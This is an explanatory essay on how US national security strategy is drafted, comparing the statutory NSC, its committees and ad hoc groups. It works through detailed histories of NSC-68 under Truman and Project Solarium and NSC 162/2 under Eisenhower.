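# Who writes national security strategy in a crisis, standing councils or ad hoc working groups?

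## What is a national security council, and what counts as writing strategy?

A national security council is a committee of senior officials that advises a head of government on problems that involve some combination of diplomacy, defense, intelligence and the economy. Many countries have one. The National Security Act of 1947 created the U.S. National Security Council (NSC) and the Central Intelligence Agency, and placed the armed services under a secretary of defense. Earlier presidents had coordinated such matters personally or through informal groups of advisers. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022) traces the change to the Second World War and its aftermath, when officials had to settle military and diplomatic questions together, including the future of Germany and Japan.

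The council often did not write the Cold War policy papers that carry its name and number. A temporary group from the State and Defense Departments, for example, wrote NSC-68, the 1950 report that called for a large American military build-up. To judge how common this is, we need to distinguish the council from the offices around it, and writing a paper from the other work that turns it into policy.

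### What the law gives the council to do

The 1947 act charged the council with advising the president on the "integration of domestic, foreign, and military policies relating to the national security", so that the armed services and civilian departments could cooperate better. The council also had to assess the country's objectives, commitments and risks against its actual and potential military power, consider policies that concerned several departments, and make recommendations to the president on both. The president could also assign it other work. Congress has since reworded the section but kept these core duties. In 2018 it added a fourth, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, which is to coordinate the response to hostile foreign influence campaigns "without assuming operational authority".

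The section gives the council no power to commit money, command forces or overrule a department, and it does not require the president to wait for the council's advice or follow it. The president chairs the meetings. A "council decision" is therefore the president's own decision, made at a council meeting.

Congress created the National Security Council but could not make the president use it. According to the State Department's *History of the National Security Council* (1997), Harry Truman, the first president to have the council, disliked the idea of Congress legislating who could advise him on national security. He attended the first session in September 1947 and then missed 45 of the next 55.

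Congress controls the list of permanent members. The original members were the president, the secretaries of state, defense, the army, the navy and the air force, and the chairman of the National Security Resources Board, an agency for industrial and civilian mobilization. In 1949 Congress removed the three service secretaries and added the vice president. It added the secretary of energy in 2007, the secretary of the treasury in 2017 and the director of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in 2022. The president may also name other members. The Trump administration's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), the presidential memorandum that set up the current system, added the attorney general, the secretary of the interior, the White House chief of staff and the national security adviser. The director of national intelligence and the chairman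 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff attend without a vote.

### The council, its staff and its committees

The Congressional Research Service points out that "the NSC" can mean the council of senior officials, the staff that supports it, or the process by which the White House settles disputes between departments. Much confusion about who wrote what comes from mixing up these meanings.

The staff works for the president. By law it is headed by a civilian executive secretary and limited to 200 professional members, many of whom are on loan from departments. In practice the national security adviser directs it, although the State Department's historians found no provision for that post in the 1947 act or in any amendment up to 1997. The staff had no substantive part in making policy in the council's first years. It has since become a major influence, though its size and influence vary with each president.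 Ynetnews' *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown*, which relays a CNN investigation, put Joe Biden's NSC staff at more than 300 people and said that Donald Trump had cut his from about 200 to less than half that.

Beneath the council sit committees of officials from the departments. The Trump administration's memorandum keeps the three tiers that most recent presidents have used:

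- Policy Coordination Committees, usually at the level of assistant secretary, do the daily work and develop options. NSC staff chair them, and a chair may set up smaller working groups.
- The Deputies Committee, made up largely of the second-ranking officials of departments, checks that issues are ready for decision and monitors what happens afterwards.
- The Principals Committee is a meeting of cabinet members with the national security adviser in the chair. It sends recommendations to the president.

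The Principals Committee is a partial exception to the rule that the system only advises. It may issue policy guidance on matters that do not need the president's attention, but only if every voting official present backs the same option or formally abstains. A single objection sends the matter to the council.

The Belfer Center's *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)* describes how, in theory, options flow up through these tiers and decisions flow down. In practice, council meetings chaired by the president are relatively infrequent in most administrations, according to AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats. AFSA treats the president's informal circle of advisers, which may include people outside government, as a pillar of the system alongside the committees and the staff. In KIOS's radio report *All eyes are on Rubio as he navigates the world* (2026), an unnamed official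 in the present White House called its method "a top-down, not a bottom-up process".

### Councils, standing bodies, commissions and ad hoc groups

The NSC is a *statutory council*: an act of the legislature fixes its existence, membership and duties, and only another act can abolish it.

A president can also use an executive order to create a *standing body*, one that exists before any particular crisis and has no set end date. Dwight Eisenhower created the Operations Coordinating Board this way in September 1953 to follow up on council decisions. John F. Kennedy revoked the order in February 1961, within a month of taking office, abolishing the board. A body's legal basis can change. The Homeland Security Council began with an executive order in October 2001 and gained a statutory basis the following year.

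An *advisory commission* is a temporary panel, mostly of people from outside government, that makes recommendations but has no power to carry them out. In 1916, Congress created the Council of National Defense to plan economic mobilization and allowed the president to appoint a commission of outside specialists to help the council's cabinet members.

An *ad hoc group* is a task force or working group set up for one problem and expected to dissolve afterwards. The newest prominent example is the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force on artificial intelligence that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a group under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with three vice chairs from federal agencies and 120 days to report. Like an advisory commission, it includes outside participants, among them the former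 secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but serving officials lead it.

Ad hoc groups can also be hard to distinguish from the council, because councils set up their own. A working group under a Policy Coordination Committee is temporary but still part of the council system. It helps to know who picked a group's members and who received its draft.

### Six steps in making a strategy

A strategy paper sets out what a government wants, which threats it ranks highest and what means it will use. Congress requires some of these papers. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and National Security* cites the National Security Strategy as one report that the executive branch must submit to Congress. Presidents commission others because something has gone wrong or they fear it will.

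Writing strategy involves six steps, and different people can control each one. Suppose a hostile state starts cutting the undersea cables that carry a country's internet traffic.

| Step | What it involves | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Asking for a study; setting its question and deadline | The president asks for a plan within 60 days |
| Drafting | Writing the text and choosing the options in it | Eight diplomats and defense officials propose naval patrols and immediate sanctions |
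| Clearing | Letting each affected department review the draft and object | A council committee circulates the draft; the treasury objects, and the sanctions become a later measure |
| Costing | Estimating the price and finding the money | The budget office finds the patrols twice as expensive as the drafters assumed and halves them |
| Approving | Accepting, amending or rejecting the result | The president signs the amended paper |
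| Carrying out | Issuing orders, spending the money, checking progress | The navy sails; council staff review progress every month |

The eight officials wrote this strategy, but the treasury and the budget office also shaped it. Without them, the country would have imposed sanctions at once and had twice as many ships at sea. The council drafted nothing, but its committee gave the treasury a place to object, which changed the policy. If every department had initialed the draft unread, the council would have done little more than deliver the paper, even though the meetings, the signature and the number on the cover would have been the same.

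Real systems split the steps in much the same way. According to the State Department, its own Policy Planning Staff wrote most of the draft papers under Truman, the council discussed them, the president approved the result, and the bureaucracy then received its instructions. So even when there was no crisis, council papers were usually written outside the council.

The current memorandum divides the work more finely. It makes the national security adviser responsible at council level for "ensuring that the necessary papers are prepared", but this wording does not specify who writes them. The staff must lay out the risks and costs of each option for the president. It may also add options that the departments did not propose, which is a form of drafting. The deputy director of the budget office, which would normally do the costing, is invited to the Deputies Committee but is not listed as a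 regular attendee.

### What makes it a crisis

A crisis is a situation that decision-makers see as a serious threat and that leaves them little time to respond. It often takes them by surprise. Because the definition depends on their perception, a danger that experts have described for years becomes a crisis when decision-makers come to believe they must act soon.

Crises call for two kinds of work, on different timescales. Some decisions take hours or days, such as whether to move a fleet, return fire or close an airspace. These may produce orders and meeting notes but no strategy paper. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States confronted the Soviet Union over missiles in Cuba, Kennedy relied on what the Belfer Center calls an ad hoc group of the NSC. With so little time, officials may order, draft and approve a plan in one room without working out its cost.

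Strategy papers are usually written in the weeks or months after a shock, when the threat still feels urgent but nobody needs an answer that day. Examples include NSC-68, which followed the first Soviet atomic test by months, and the report of a task force given 120 days. The slower pace gives departments time to object and budget officials time to estimate costs, so a council has several chances to alter the result. Whether a council took part in an overnight decision is therefore weak evidence of whether it shaped a paper that took ten weeks, and vice versa.

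### How to tell whether a council mattered

A council shaped a policy if its work changed any of five things: an option that reached the president, the text of the paper, its cost, its date, or the decision itself. The best evidence is a pair of drafts with a council discussion between them, or minutes that link an amendment to an objection raised there. Testimony from participants is useful but weaker, especially when they are defending an office they used to run. A document number or a list of attendees shows only that the paper went through the council.

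The reporting on Trump's 2026 war with Iran shows how demanding this test is. According to Ynetnews, which relayed the account, former officials argued that a broader council could have coordinated better with the Gulf states and looked harder at the risk that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Iran did close it. The White House rejected the criticism and said it was "beyond laughable" to suggest that the relevant agencies had no part in the planning.

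The former officials' claim is plausible, and it usefully identifies options and analysis that were missing. But most of them spoke anonymously, and none of this shows what the president would have chosen with a fuller paper. Another source in the same account doubted that more aircraft carriers could have changed Iran's calculation about the strait once the bombing had begun. Two of the former officials also granted that a smaller council can act faster in a crisis.

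The test can also miss real influence. Drafters who know that the treasury will object in committee may leave the sanctions out from the start, so no later draft will show a deletion. Historians can sometimes discover this from letters or memoirs, but often they can't.

Attributing a strategy to one office is even harder when one person holds several posts. Curtis (2026), in *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor*, reported that Rubio had formally become national security adviser while remaining secretary of state. He sits on the council, directs its staff and runs the department whose planners wrote most of Truman's drafts. If he cuts a paragraph from a strategy paper, the drafts will show the change but not whether he made it as adviser or as secretary.

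## Who wrote NSC-68?

The State Department's Policy Planning Staff wrote most of NSC-68 between February and April 1950, working with a handful of Defense Department officials. The National Security Council had told its own staff to write a very similar paper that January, but the president gave the job to others within the month. After the text was finished, Council committees spent the next eight months working out what carrying it out would cost.

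### The paper before it

NSC-68 replaced NSC 20/4, an earlier statement with a similar history. In May 1948 Truman told his secretary of defense, James Forrestal, to keep the military budget for fiscal year 1950 under $15 billion. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June. Forrestal began to doubt that $15 billion would pay for an adequate defense, and in July he asked the council for a statement of the risks the country faced, its objectives and the measures it needed.

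The Policy Planning Staff supplied the answers. The State Department had set up this office in May 1947 to think about long-range policy, under George Kennan, the diplomat who had proposed "containing" Soviet power until the Soviet system mellowed or broke up. Kennan's staff had already written a paper on the risks and was writing another on objectives, and these became NSC 20/1 and 20/2. Truman approved the final version, NSC 20/4, in November 1948. Drew (1994), in *NSC-68*, an edition of the main documents with commentary, says that it reflected Kennan's views throughout. The following week Forrestal appealed to Truman for $16.9 billion, partly on the basis of the new paper, but Truman was not convinced.

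### The council's order to its own staff

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, earlier than American officials had expected, and in October the Chinese Communists proclaimed the People's Republic. The council still had no single paper that weighed American commitments against military power, although the 1947 act had made that assessment the council's first duty.

Souers, its executive secretary, wanted to fix that. In *Assessment and Appraisal of U.S. Objectives, Commitments, and Risks*, he reminded members that they had made such a study a permanent assignment of the staff at their first meeting, in September 1947. The staff had spent the two years since on papers about particular countries and subjects, because Souers thought the larger study needed that groundwork. He now proposed an integrated appraisal covering both a continuation of present conditions and a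 war in the near future. At its 51st meeting, on 5 January 1950, the council told the staff to write one.

Souers called NSC 20/4 the outstanding project of his staff's first two years. If Drew is right, Kennan's office wrote it. Souers may have meant only that his staff had prepared the paper for the council's agenda, but a historian who took his memorandum at face value would wrongly credit the staff with writing it.

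On 31 January, Truman replaced the council's order with his own. As he approved work toward a hydrogen bomb, he directed the secretaries of state and defense, rather than the council's staff, to reexamine American objectives in peace and war, and the effect of those objectives on strategic plans, in light of the Soviet Union's atomic and possible thermonuclear weapons.

Paul Nitze, who had replaced Kennan as director of the Policy Planning Staff at the start of that month, later claimed to have written this order. In an interview with McKinzie (1990), in *Paul H. Nitze Oral History Interviews, August 5 and August 6, 1975*, he described drafting the president's decision paper on the hydrogen bomb for Dean Acheson, the secretary of state. He said he ended it with a paragraph calling for the review to satisfy David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who had objected that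 the government had not thought through its strategy for a world with such weapons. The directive's wording fits this account. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* reproduces it at the start, where it begins "That the President direct the Secretary of State", which is how advisers phrase a recommendation.

Acheson was also considering a paper of this kind before Truman asked for one. He mentioned it to Souers, the council's former secretary, on 19 January, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*. The office that wrote the report had therefore helped to order it.

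Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* concludes that Truman's directive "in effect, nullified" the order of 5 January. This is nearly right, because State and Defense were now doing the work, but the council's order formally remained in place. The State Department later published minutes of the new group in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, its documentary history of American diplomacy. According to a note to the department's *Record of the Meeting of the State–Defense Policy Review Group* (1950) for 27 February, the group decided at its second meeting that its work would also count, until completed, as the two departments' contribution to the study that the council had ordered.

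### Why the council's staff lost the job

The council had almost nobody who could write such a paper. James Lay, who succeeded Souers, kept what the biography calls a skeletal staff, and there was not yet an influential national security adviser with his own team. The Policy Planning Staff had more people and more influence on policy throughout Truman's presidency. It also had a formal role in council business, since its charter included preparing the State Department's position on whatever came before the council.

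Truman skipped most of the council's meetings and had given it little reason to grow. By Drew's count, he attended 12 of 51 meetings before the Korean War began in June 1950. The total of 51 is too low, because the council held its 51st meeting on 5 January and its 55th on 20 April, but the proportion is close to the State Department's. Truman preferred to make decisions with a few advisers from the departments.

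Acheson and Nitze had a further reason to be wary of the full council, because advocates of higher spending had recently lost there. On 30 September 1949, one week after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test, the council discussed the effects of a cut in the military budget, and Truman approved the cut. Fordham (1997), in *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change*, quotes Edwin Nourse, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, as arguing that large deficits were "no less a risk than our diplomatic or military risks". The State Department protested and saved some foreign aid, but Louis Johnson, Forrestal's successor as secretary of defense, stopped the armed services from resisting their share of the cuts. Fordham cites no document in which Acheson or Nitze gives this defeat as a reason for working elsewhere, but they had recently seen economic officials on the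 council argue successfully against higher spending.

### The drafters and their readers

The State-Defense Policy Review Group first met on 8 February. Five officials from the State Department, four from Defense, and Lay for the council attended the meeting on 27 February. By then, eight of the report's nine planned sections existed in draft.

Nitze credited his own staff with the writing. He named his deputy, John Ferguson, who helped organize the paper; John Paton Davies, who supplied the phrase "frustrate the Kremlin design"; Robert Tufts, whom he called a tower of strength; Robert Hooker, who helped with the ideological passages; and Charles Burton Marshall. Of these, only Tufts appears in the attendance lists for 27 February and 10 March. The Review Group seems mainly to have discussed a text that the planners wrote between meetings.

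The Defense members had less influence on the draft than the work had on their own views. Truman Landon, an air force general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff, arrived with a short list of requests from the services, such as a few more air wings and divisions. Nitze recalled that after a week or two Landon accepted that the group was rethinking the whole strategy, and from then on provided the information and military support the group needed.

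The sharpest dispute inside the State Department was about what Soviet leaders wanted. Kennan and Charles Bohlen, another Soviet specialist, thought that early drafts overstated Moscow's ambition to expand. Bohlen believed the leaders' first priority was holding power at home, followed by controlling their satellites, and only then spreading their system. Nitze moved the language toward this view but never satisfied either man. The group relied on intelligence estimates of Soviet strength, some of them badly inflated. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had about 175 combat-capable divisions, but only a third of them later proved to be at full strength.

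Lay, the council's one representative, had a small influence on the draft. According to the State Department's record of the 10 March meeting (1950), he and Landon warned that the draft might have to state American objectives more clearly, because the Joint Chiefs would plan from them and the president "would need something specific to approve". This advice was useful for getting the paper approved, but it did not address the choice of strategy.

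Outside consultants also read the drafts. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, agreed that the United States had to make a greater effort. But he thought the drafters were not candid enough about the differences between kinds of military strength, and he asked whether they were sure the contrast with the Soviet Union was one between "jet black and pure white". Chester Barnard, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, thought they underrated what the American economy could do in wartime. Nitze conceded to him that the draft tended to exaggerate Russian strength and said his staff was already rewriting the relevant chapter.

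Henry Smyth, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, raised a more basic objection. He saw no harm in trying to negotiate with Moscow before a build-up, since even failed talks would make the situation clearer to Americans. Nitze replied that talks could succeed only if the United States negotiated from strength. He also feared that the Russians would make superficially attractive offers and that rejecting them would divide the country. The drafters decided that the build-up should come before negotiations.

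Fordham concludes that the consultations produced few changes and that their purpose was to win over people who could influence opinion. The minutes mostly support this. Barnard spent much of his time on a proposal for a panel of five or ten respected citizens who would see the secret material and vouch for the government's conclusions. On 16 March the participants discussed restating the paper's themes for the public in short "Hemingway sentences".

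It is harder to settle whether NSC-68 was salesmanship. Drew credits Nitze with saying that the drafters sought "a gospel which lends itself to preaching", but in the minutes Smyth says this, complaining that the paper lacked one. Nitze answered that he had something of the kind in mind but that it might fit better in a speech for the president. This exchange supports Nitze's account in a 1993 lecture, which Drew reprints, that the drafters were writing for top officials and left the public for later. But in 1953 Nitze had acknowledged that the paper was meant to start a political campaign for more defense money, and that only about one percent of its information was really secret.

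### How the signatures were collected

Johnson had promised Truman a military budget of about $13 billion. NSC-68 implied much higher spending, and it now needed Johnson's signature. He had also ordered that all contact between the military and the State Department pass through his office, and had made James Burns, a retired major general, the go-between.

Nitze remembered worrying that Johnson knew too little about the draft, so he arranged through Burns to have him briefed. Other evidence suggests Nitze was less open with Johnson than this account implies. Fordham writes that the drafters had not kept Johnson fully informed because they had no reason to expect his support. According to the biography, Nitze classified the paper top secret mainly to keep it from Johnson. On 22 March, the day of the briefing, he also sent Acheson a plan in which Acheson would stress that the White House had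 asked for the study, and Nitze and Landon would then present it as a united front.

The plan failed at the meeting, which lasted less than a quarter of an hour. According to the minutes, Johnson said that neither he nor Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had read the draft, and that he had learned of it only that morning. When Nitze began to outline the conclusions, Johnson said he did not want to hear them. Nitze recalled that Johnson called the whole effort a conspiracy by Nitze and Landon against his budget and walked out with the chiefs, and that Burns put his head down on Nitze's desk and wept.

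Johnson then left for a NATO conference in The Hague, a trip Acheson had known about when he scheduled the briefing. While Johnson was away, the report circulated in the Defense Department, where the Joint Chiefs and the civilian secretaries of the army, navy and air force approved it. Within a few days of his return, he received a covering letter that all of them and Acheson had endorsed. Johnson signed it rather than dissent alone, and the report went to the White House on 7 April. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that some accounts date the report to 14 April because that date is on the cover sheet Lay used when he sent it to the council.

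Both departments approved the text, so this was formally interagency clearance, but the drafters gathered endorsements in an order that left Johnson no chance to bargain over it. There is no account of him changing a line. Nitze called the support inside the Pentagon "a revolt from within." The officers who helped him knew that the paper would require spending above Johnson's budget ceiling.

Frank Pace, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, had even less leverage. He read the report but was not persuaded, and reportedly quoted figures to Nitze on how much federal spending the economy could stand. On 26 March James Webb, the under secretary of state, visited Truman on vacation in Key West, showed him the paper and proposed making Pace secretary of the army. Truman agreed. Fordham admits that the evidence linking Pace's removal to NSC-68 is circumstantial, but Webb raised both matters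 in the same conversation, which suggests a link.

### Why the report had no price

NSC-68 did not estimate the cost of the policy it proposed. Over forty years, Nitze gave three different reasons for this omission. In 1953, at a seminar with Acheson and former colleagues, he said that with a figure in the text "we never would have gotten the concurrences that we did get". In 1975 he told McKinzie that a proper estimate takes hundreds of people, so the group left the costing for a second phase. In the 1993 lecture he attributed the decision to Acheson, who wanted the government to choose its policy first and deal with the means separately.

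These reasons are compatible, and the second is plainly true of a ten-person group with two months. But the 1953 explanation deserves the most weight because Nitze gave it only three years after the event, it does not make the process look good, and it fits what happened with Johnson. As a secretary of defense who had promised $13 billion, Johnson could have objected to a number four times as large much more easily than to a general call for strength.

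His recollections of the number differ too, and similar figures in the sources refer to different things.

| Figure | What it covered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $12.5–13.5 billion a year | Johnson's ceiling for the military budget | Nitze in 1975 and 1993; Drew |
| $45 billion in total | A defense able to stop a Soviet attack at the Rhine | Estimate by Nitze and European officials, spring 1949, cited by Fordham |
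| $40 billion in total | Conventional arms for Western Europe alone | Nitze to the Review Group, 27 February 1950 |
| $50 billion a year | The whole American security effort, including more than defense | Nitze in 1953 |
| About $40 billion | The program as a whole, partly economic | Nitze in 1975 |
| About $40 billion a year for four to five years | The American military budget | Nitze in 1993 |
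| $48.2 billion | The defense budget for fiscal 1951 that Truman eventually endorsed | Drew |

The $40 billion in the February minutes was the cost of equipping about sixty European divisions, not the sum Nitze later remembered. His 1953 and 1993 recollections are consistent if the drafters had in mind about $40 billion a year for the military and another $10 billion for foreign aid and other programs. The 1975 version does not fit, because its $40 billion already includes economic spending. Even so, all three recollections imply a total of at least three times Johnson's ceiling.

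Truman endorsed $48.2 billion for fiscal 1951, about 3.7 times the ceiling. By then the United States was fighting in Korea, and his directive of September 1950 combined the needs of that war with the longer build-up, so the figure includes more than the cost of NSC-68.

### What the council did with it

Charles Murphy, Truman's special counsel, was so impressed by the report that he stayed at home for a day to study it, and on 5 April he spent nearly two hours with the group that wrote it. When Truman returned from Key West on 10 April, Murphy advised him to refer the report to the National Security Council and to bring in Leon Keyserling, the acting chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, who had argued for higher military spending the year before.

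Truman referred NSC-68 to the council on 12 April, within five days of receiving it. He asked for "a clearer indication of the programs" and for estimates of their probable cost, a question the drafters had left out. The council discussed the report on 20 April, and an ad hoc committee began on the estimates.

The council did the costing, but through another temporary group that included Nitze. This committee was broader than the Review Group, with members from the Treasury and the Bureau of the Budget as well as State and Defense. Pace's successor, Frederick Lawton, stayed out of the argument and sent William Schaub, the deputy chief of his estimates division. Schaub objected vigorously to the expense, but Fordham finds that he had no effect because most of the others outranked him. Murphy remembered that when members asked Keyserling how much the country could afford, he usually answered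 that he did not know but they had not reached that limit yet.

North Korea invaded the South in late June, before the estimates were ready. Two months later the committee met the council's senior staff, a panel of departmental representatives. Lay (1950), in *Meeting With the Ad Hoc Committee on NSC 68*, recorded that the participants generally doubted that the proposed programs, especially the military ones, were adequate, and generally agreed that the programs would not meet the report's objectives fast enough. They asked the Defense and Joint Chiefs members to obtain revised programs and estimates, and decided to ask Truman to move the deadline from 1 to 15 September. They also agreed to concentrate on realistic figures for fiscal 1951 and 1952, with tentative projections through 1955.

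The minutes are good evidence that a council body affected the policy, because they connect a discussion to a demand for new programs and a later date. Here the council's committees pushed for a larger program, although they are often thought to restrain policy. It is hard to say how much the committee structure mattered, because this was the second month of a war and any group of officials might have asked for more.

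The rest took until the end of the year:

- NSC-68/1, the committee's first account of the programs and their cost, reached the council on 21 September.
- In NSC-68/2, on 30 September, Truman approved the conclusions of the original report but postponed action on the estimates until the committee had revised them.
- Chinese troops drove back American and allied forces in Korea in November, and the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs decided to speed up the build-up by two years. The revised programs and estimates, NSC-68/3, followed on 8 December.
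- Truman approved them with minor changes on 14 December in NSC-68/4, and declared a national emergency two days later.

The original text had taken about two months to write and the programs and costs took eight.

### A small group, ordinary coordination or a war

Drew's introduction says that devising the strategy fell to a small group in State and Defense. Yet he also describes the strategy as the result of "an iterative process involving interagency coordination", much like the one in use when he was writing. That description is fair only for the months after 12 April, when several departments worked through successive versions and the president twice asked for better figures. Only two departments took part in the drafting, and the head of one refused to hear the conclusions.

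The small group influenced policy more by choosing among competing options than by its prose. NSC-68 was arguably not very original. It formally concluded that the objectives in NSC 20/4 were still valid, and Nitze himself denied that it was a sharp break in policy. It departed from earlier policy in the scale of the effort and in its emphasis on American military strength over economic aid. These were the points in dispute, and the group settled them before the paper reached Truman. He received no rival draft that presented the early negotiations Smyth favored, or Kennan's narrower view of the military task, as a serious alternative. Kennan had thought that two or three marine divisions would be enough.

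The Korean War is the main rival explanation for the build-up. Samuel Wells, a historian whom Fordham criticizes, argued that the Soviet bomb and the Communist victory in China prompted the report, but that the administration would not have approved a major increase in spending without the war. Melvyn Leffler, another historian, also thought that Truman would not have allowed an increase before Korea. Nitze's testimony partly supports them. He recalled that as late as June 1950 Truman told the *New York Times* columnist Arthur Krock that he still meant to hold the defense budget to about $12.5 billion.

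Fordham disagrees on both points. He doubts that the shocks of 1949 created a sense of crisis, because Truman cut the military budget straight after them. Officials had expected the Nationalist collapse in China for at least a year, and Nitze and Keyserling favored higher spending before either shock. Fordham also cites signs that Truman had accepted some rearmament before the Korean War. In late May the White House dropped national health insurance and other expensive domestic plans from its list of urgent legislation. Murphy was preparing a major presidential speech on rearmament for June. On 8 June Truman welcomed a proposal to have Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat, coordinate the "implementation" of NSC-68, and Harriman took up the post on 16 June.

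In Fordham's view, the people around the president had changed. Nourse had resigned in November 1949 after disagreeing with Keyserling, who took his place. Acheson had replaced Kennan with Nitze. Pace had gone to the army, and Johnson's position was so weak that after the April council meeting he privately told Defense officials that his economy program was dead. By spring, Truman was hearing very different advice than he had in September.

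This account better explains why the administration was ready to spend more. It also gives the small group a larger role than writing the paper, since Acheson and Webb brought about two of the personnel changes themselves. However, Nourse resigned before the Review Group existed, and some of Fordham's evidence can be interpreted in more than one way. For example, the White House might have dropped its health plan because the plan could not pass Congress.

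His case is weaker on how much Truman was ready to spend. On 23 May the president told budget officials that the program was "definitely not as large as some of the people seemed to think" and encouraged them to keep asking questions. This suggests that he expected an increase, but nothing near $48 billion. Nitze doubted that Acheson had ever told Truman the $40 billion figure. Nitze also gave two dates for the approval. In 1975 he said that Truman had accepted the conclusions in April, and in 1993 he said September, which matches the formal record. Truman probably agreed with the argument in the spring and put off deciding how much to spend. Fordham concedes that nobody can know whether Congress would have voted the money without the war. Before the invasion, most members wanted to cut the military budget further.

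## Did a stronger formal system keep the drafting inside?

The stronger formal system kept only part of the drafting inside. Under Dwight Eisenhower, a committee of the National Security Council reviewed and reworked the papers that departments sent up. But for the basic strategy of his first year, Eisenhower had three temporary groups argue rival cases before that committee began its draft. John F. Kennedy dismantled most of this system in 1961 and relied on task forces. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an informal group prepared the options and only afterwards became a committee of the council.

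### How a paper climbed the "policy hill"

Truman used the council more after the Korean War began, attending all but 7 of the last 71 meetings of his presidency. Eisenhower used it even more. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, he chaired 329 of 366 meetings and spent more of his week on council business than on anything else.

Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's first special assistant for national security affairs, designed the system in March 1953 and later called it the "policy hill". Departments such as State and Defense first wrote a draft and tried to agree on it. It then went to the Planning Board, a committee of assistant-secretary-level officials from the council's departments, with advisers from the Joint Chiefs and the CIA. The board met every Tuesday and Friday afternoon and spent hundreds of hours on these papers. The council discussed the result on a Thursday,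 usually with the president in the chair. If he agreed, the decision went down the other side of the hill to the Operations Coordinating Board, which followed up on it through more than forty interagency working groups.

When Cutler returned to the post in January 1957, he wrote down the rules in *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Cutler)*. Recommendations should rest on papers from Planning Board sessions where the views of all affected departments were "sought, debated, and integrated". Each paper had to include a brief indication of cost and reach Council members in time for them to study it. Departments nominated their own board members, subject to the special assistant's approval, and the president appointed them. Under the rules, the president would not permanently hand an area of security policy to anyone outside the system.

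Cutler made an exception for "special cases of urgency", so the rules of even the most formal council system did not require the Planning Board to write policy in a crisis.

For ordinary business, the system brought the drafting closer to the council. Departments still wrote the first version, as they had under Truman, but the drafters now had to defend it twice a week before a committee that the president's assistant chaired. Economic officials also gained a regular part in the debate. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles disliked how much room the process gave Treasury Secretary George Humphrey to bring budget limits into foreign policy. NSC-68 had avoided this kind of argument by leaving out cost estimates.

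### Three rival strategies at the War College

Eisenhower inherited Truman's strategy, and at first his council only restated it. Lay's 1953 *Report to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* records that the council adopted the restatement, NSC 153/1, on 9 June. By then a much wider review, Project Solarium, was under way.

Eisenhower (1953), in *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State*, wrote that he had asked the commandant of the National War College to run the project for the council, and that it should take about six weeks. Three task forces would each make the case for a different strategy. The planners wanted to keep the project secret and suggested describing it as a review of national security education. According to Hudson's *Solarium at 70*, the project eventually went by the name "First National War College Round Table Seminar" and met in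 the college's basement.

The task forces were given their strategies. Cutler had outlined the three alternatives in a paper that May, and a panel was to turn them into terms of reference. Under the plan, the panel would also hear and criticize each presentation twice before the president heard it. A working committee of the council, made up of Cutler, the acting secretary of state and the director of central intelligence, coordinated the arrangements.

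The members were military officers, diplomats and outside specialists. George Kennan, whose views had lost influence when Paul Nitze's group wrote NSC-68, led Task Force A. The planners had proposed Nitze for the same team, but he does not appear among those who presented its work in July.

Lay (1953), in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)*, sent the council summaries of the three cases, which his staff had prepared and task force members had checked:

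- **Task Force A** wanted to improve the existing policy. If the United States and its allies stayed strong, it argued, Soviet power would decline in time without a general war. It proposed negotiating the reunification of Germany, and asked the government to consider announcing that it would feel free to use atomic weapons against local aggression. The program would cost about $40 billion a year, perhaps somewhat more.
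- **Task Force B** wanted to draw a line along the borders of the Soviet bloc. If the bloc's military forces crossed it, the United States would fight a general war with its full power. Washington would announce this publicly, preferably with a joint resolution of Congress. The team did not promise to cut defense spending from its present level, but expected to save the cost of smaller wars like Korea.
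- **Task Force C** thought that time was working against the United States, because within five years the Soviet Union would be able to strike it a destructive blow. It wanted to break up the Soviet bloc through political, economic, covert and military pressure. Existing policy set some of these aims only for wartime. The team hoped to achieve them without a general war but admitted that the risk of one would rise.

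The teams presented their work on 16 July to cabinet members, service chiefs and planners. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of the 155th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) list about sixty people in the room. Eisenhower said he had never attended a better staff presentation. He thought the similarities between the three cases mattered more than the differences, and asked the teams to meet and combine the best features into a single policy.

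The teams could not agree on a single position. According to Cutler's notes, A and C in particular disagreed about what the Soviet leaders intended, and after six weeks together the teams knew they would not settle the disagreement. Their differences could be "compromised into a watered-down position but not really agreed to". When Cutler reported this, the president "seemed very put out" and left him to work out the next steps. Cutler gave the job to the council's permanent machinery.

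### Who decided what in NSC 162/2

The strategy that came out of this process, NSC 162/2, had many authors:

| Stage in 1953 | Who did the work | What they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Cutler | The three strategies to compare |
| June to mid-July | The task forces | Detailed arguments, programs and estimates |
| Late July | The council's staff | The summaries that council members read |
| 30 July | The Solarium working committee | A new "basic concept" to set beside the three |
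| August to early October | The Planning Board, with help from task force members | The draft, NSC 162 |
| October | The council | Decisions on the disputed passages |

A status list by the National Security Council (1953) shows that the working committee circulated its new concept at the 30 July meeting. The council discussed it alongside the three strategies and then told the Planning Board to write a draft. The Office of the Historian catalogs NSC 162 as a Planning Board report, which is consistent with that order. The board chose what to take from the existing arguments.

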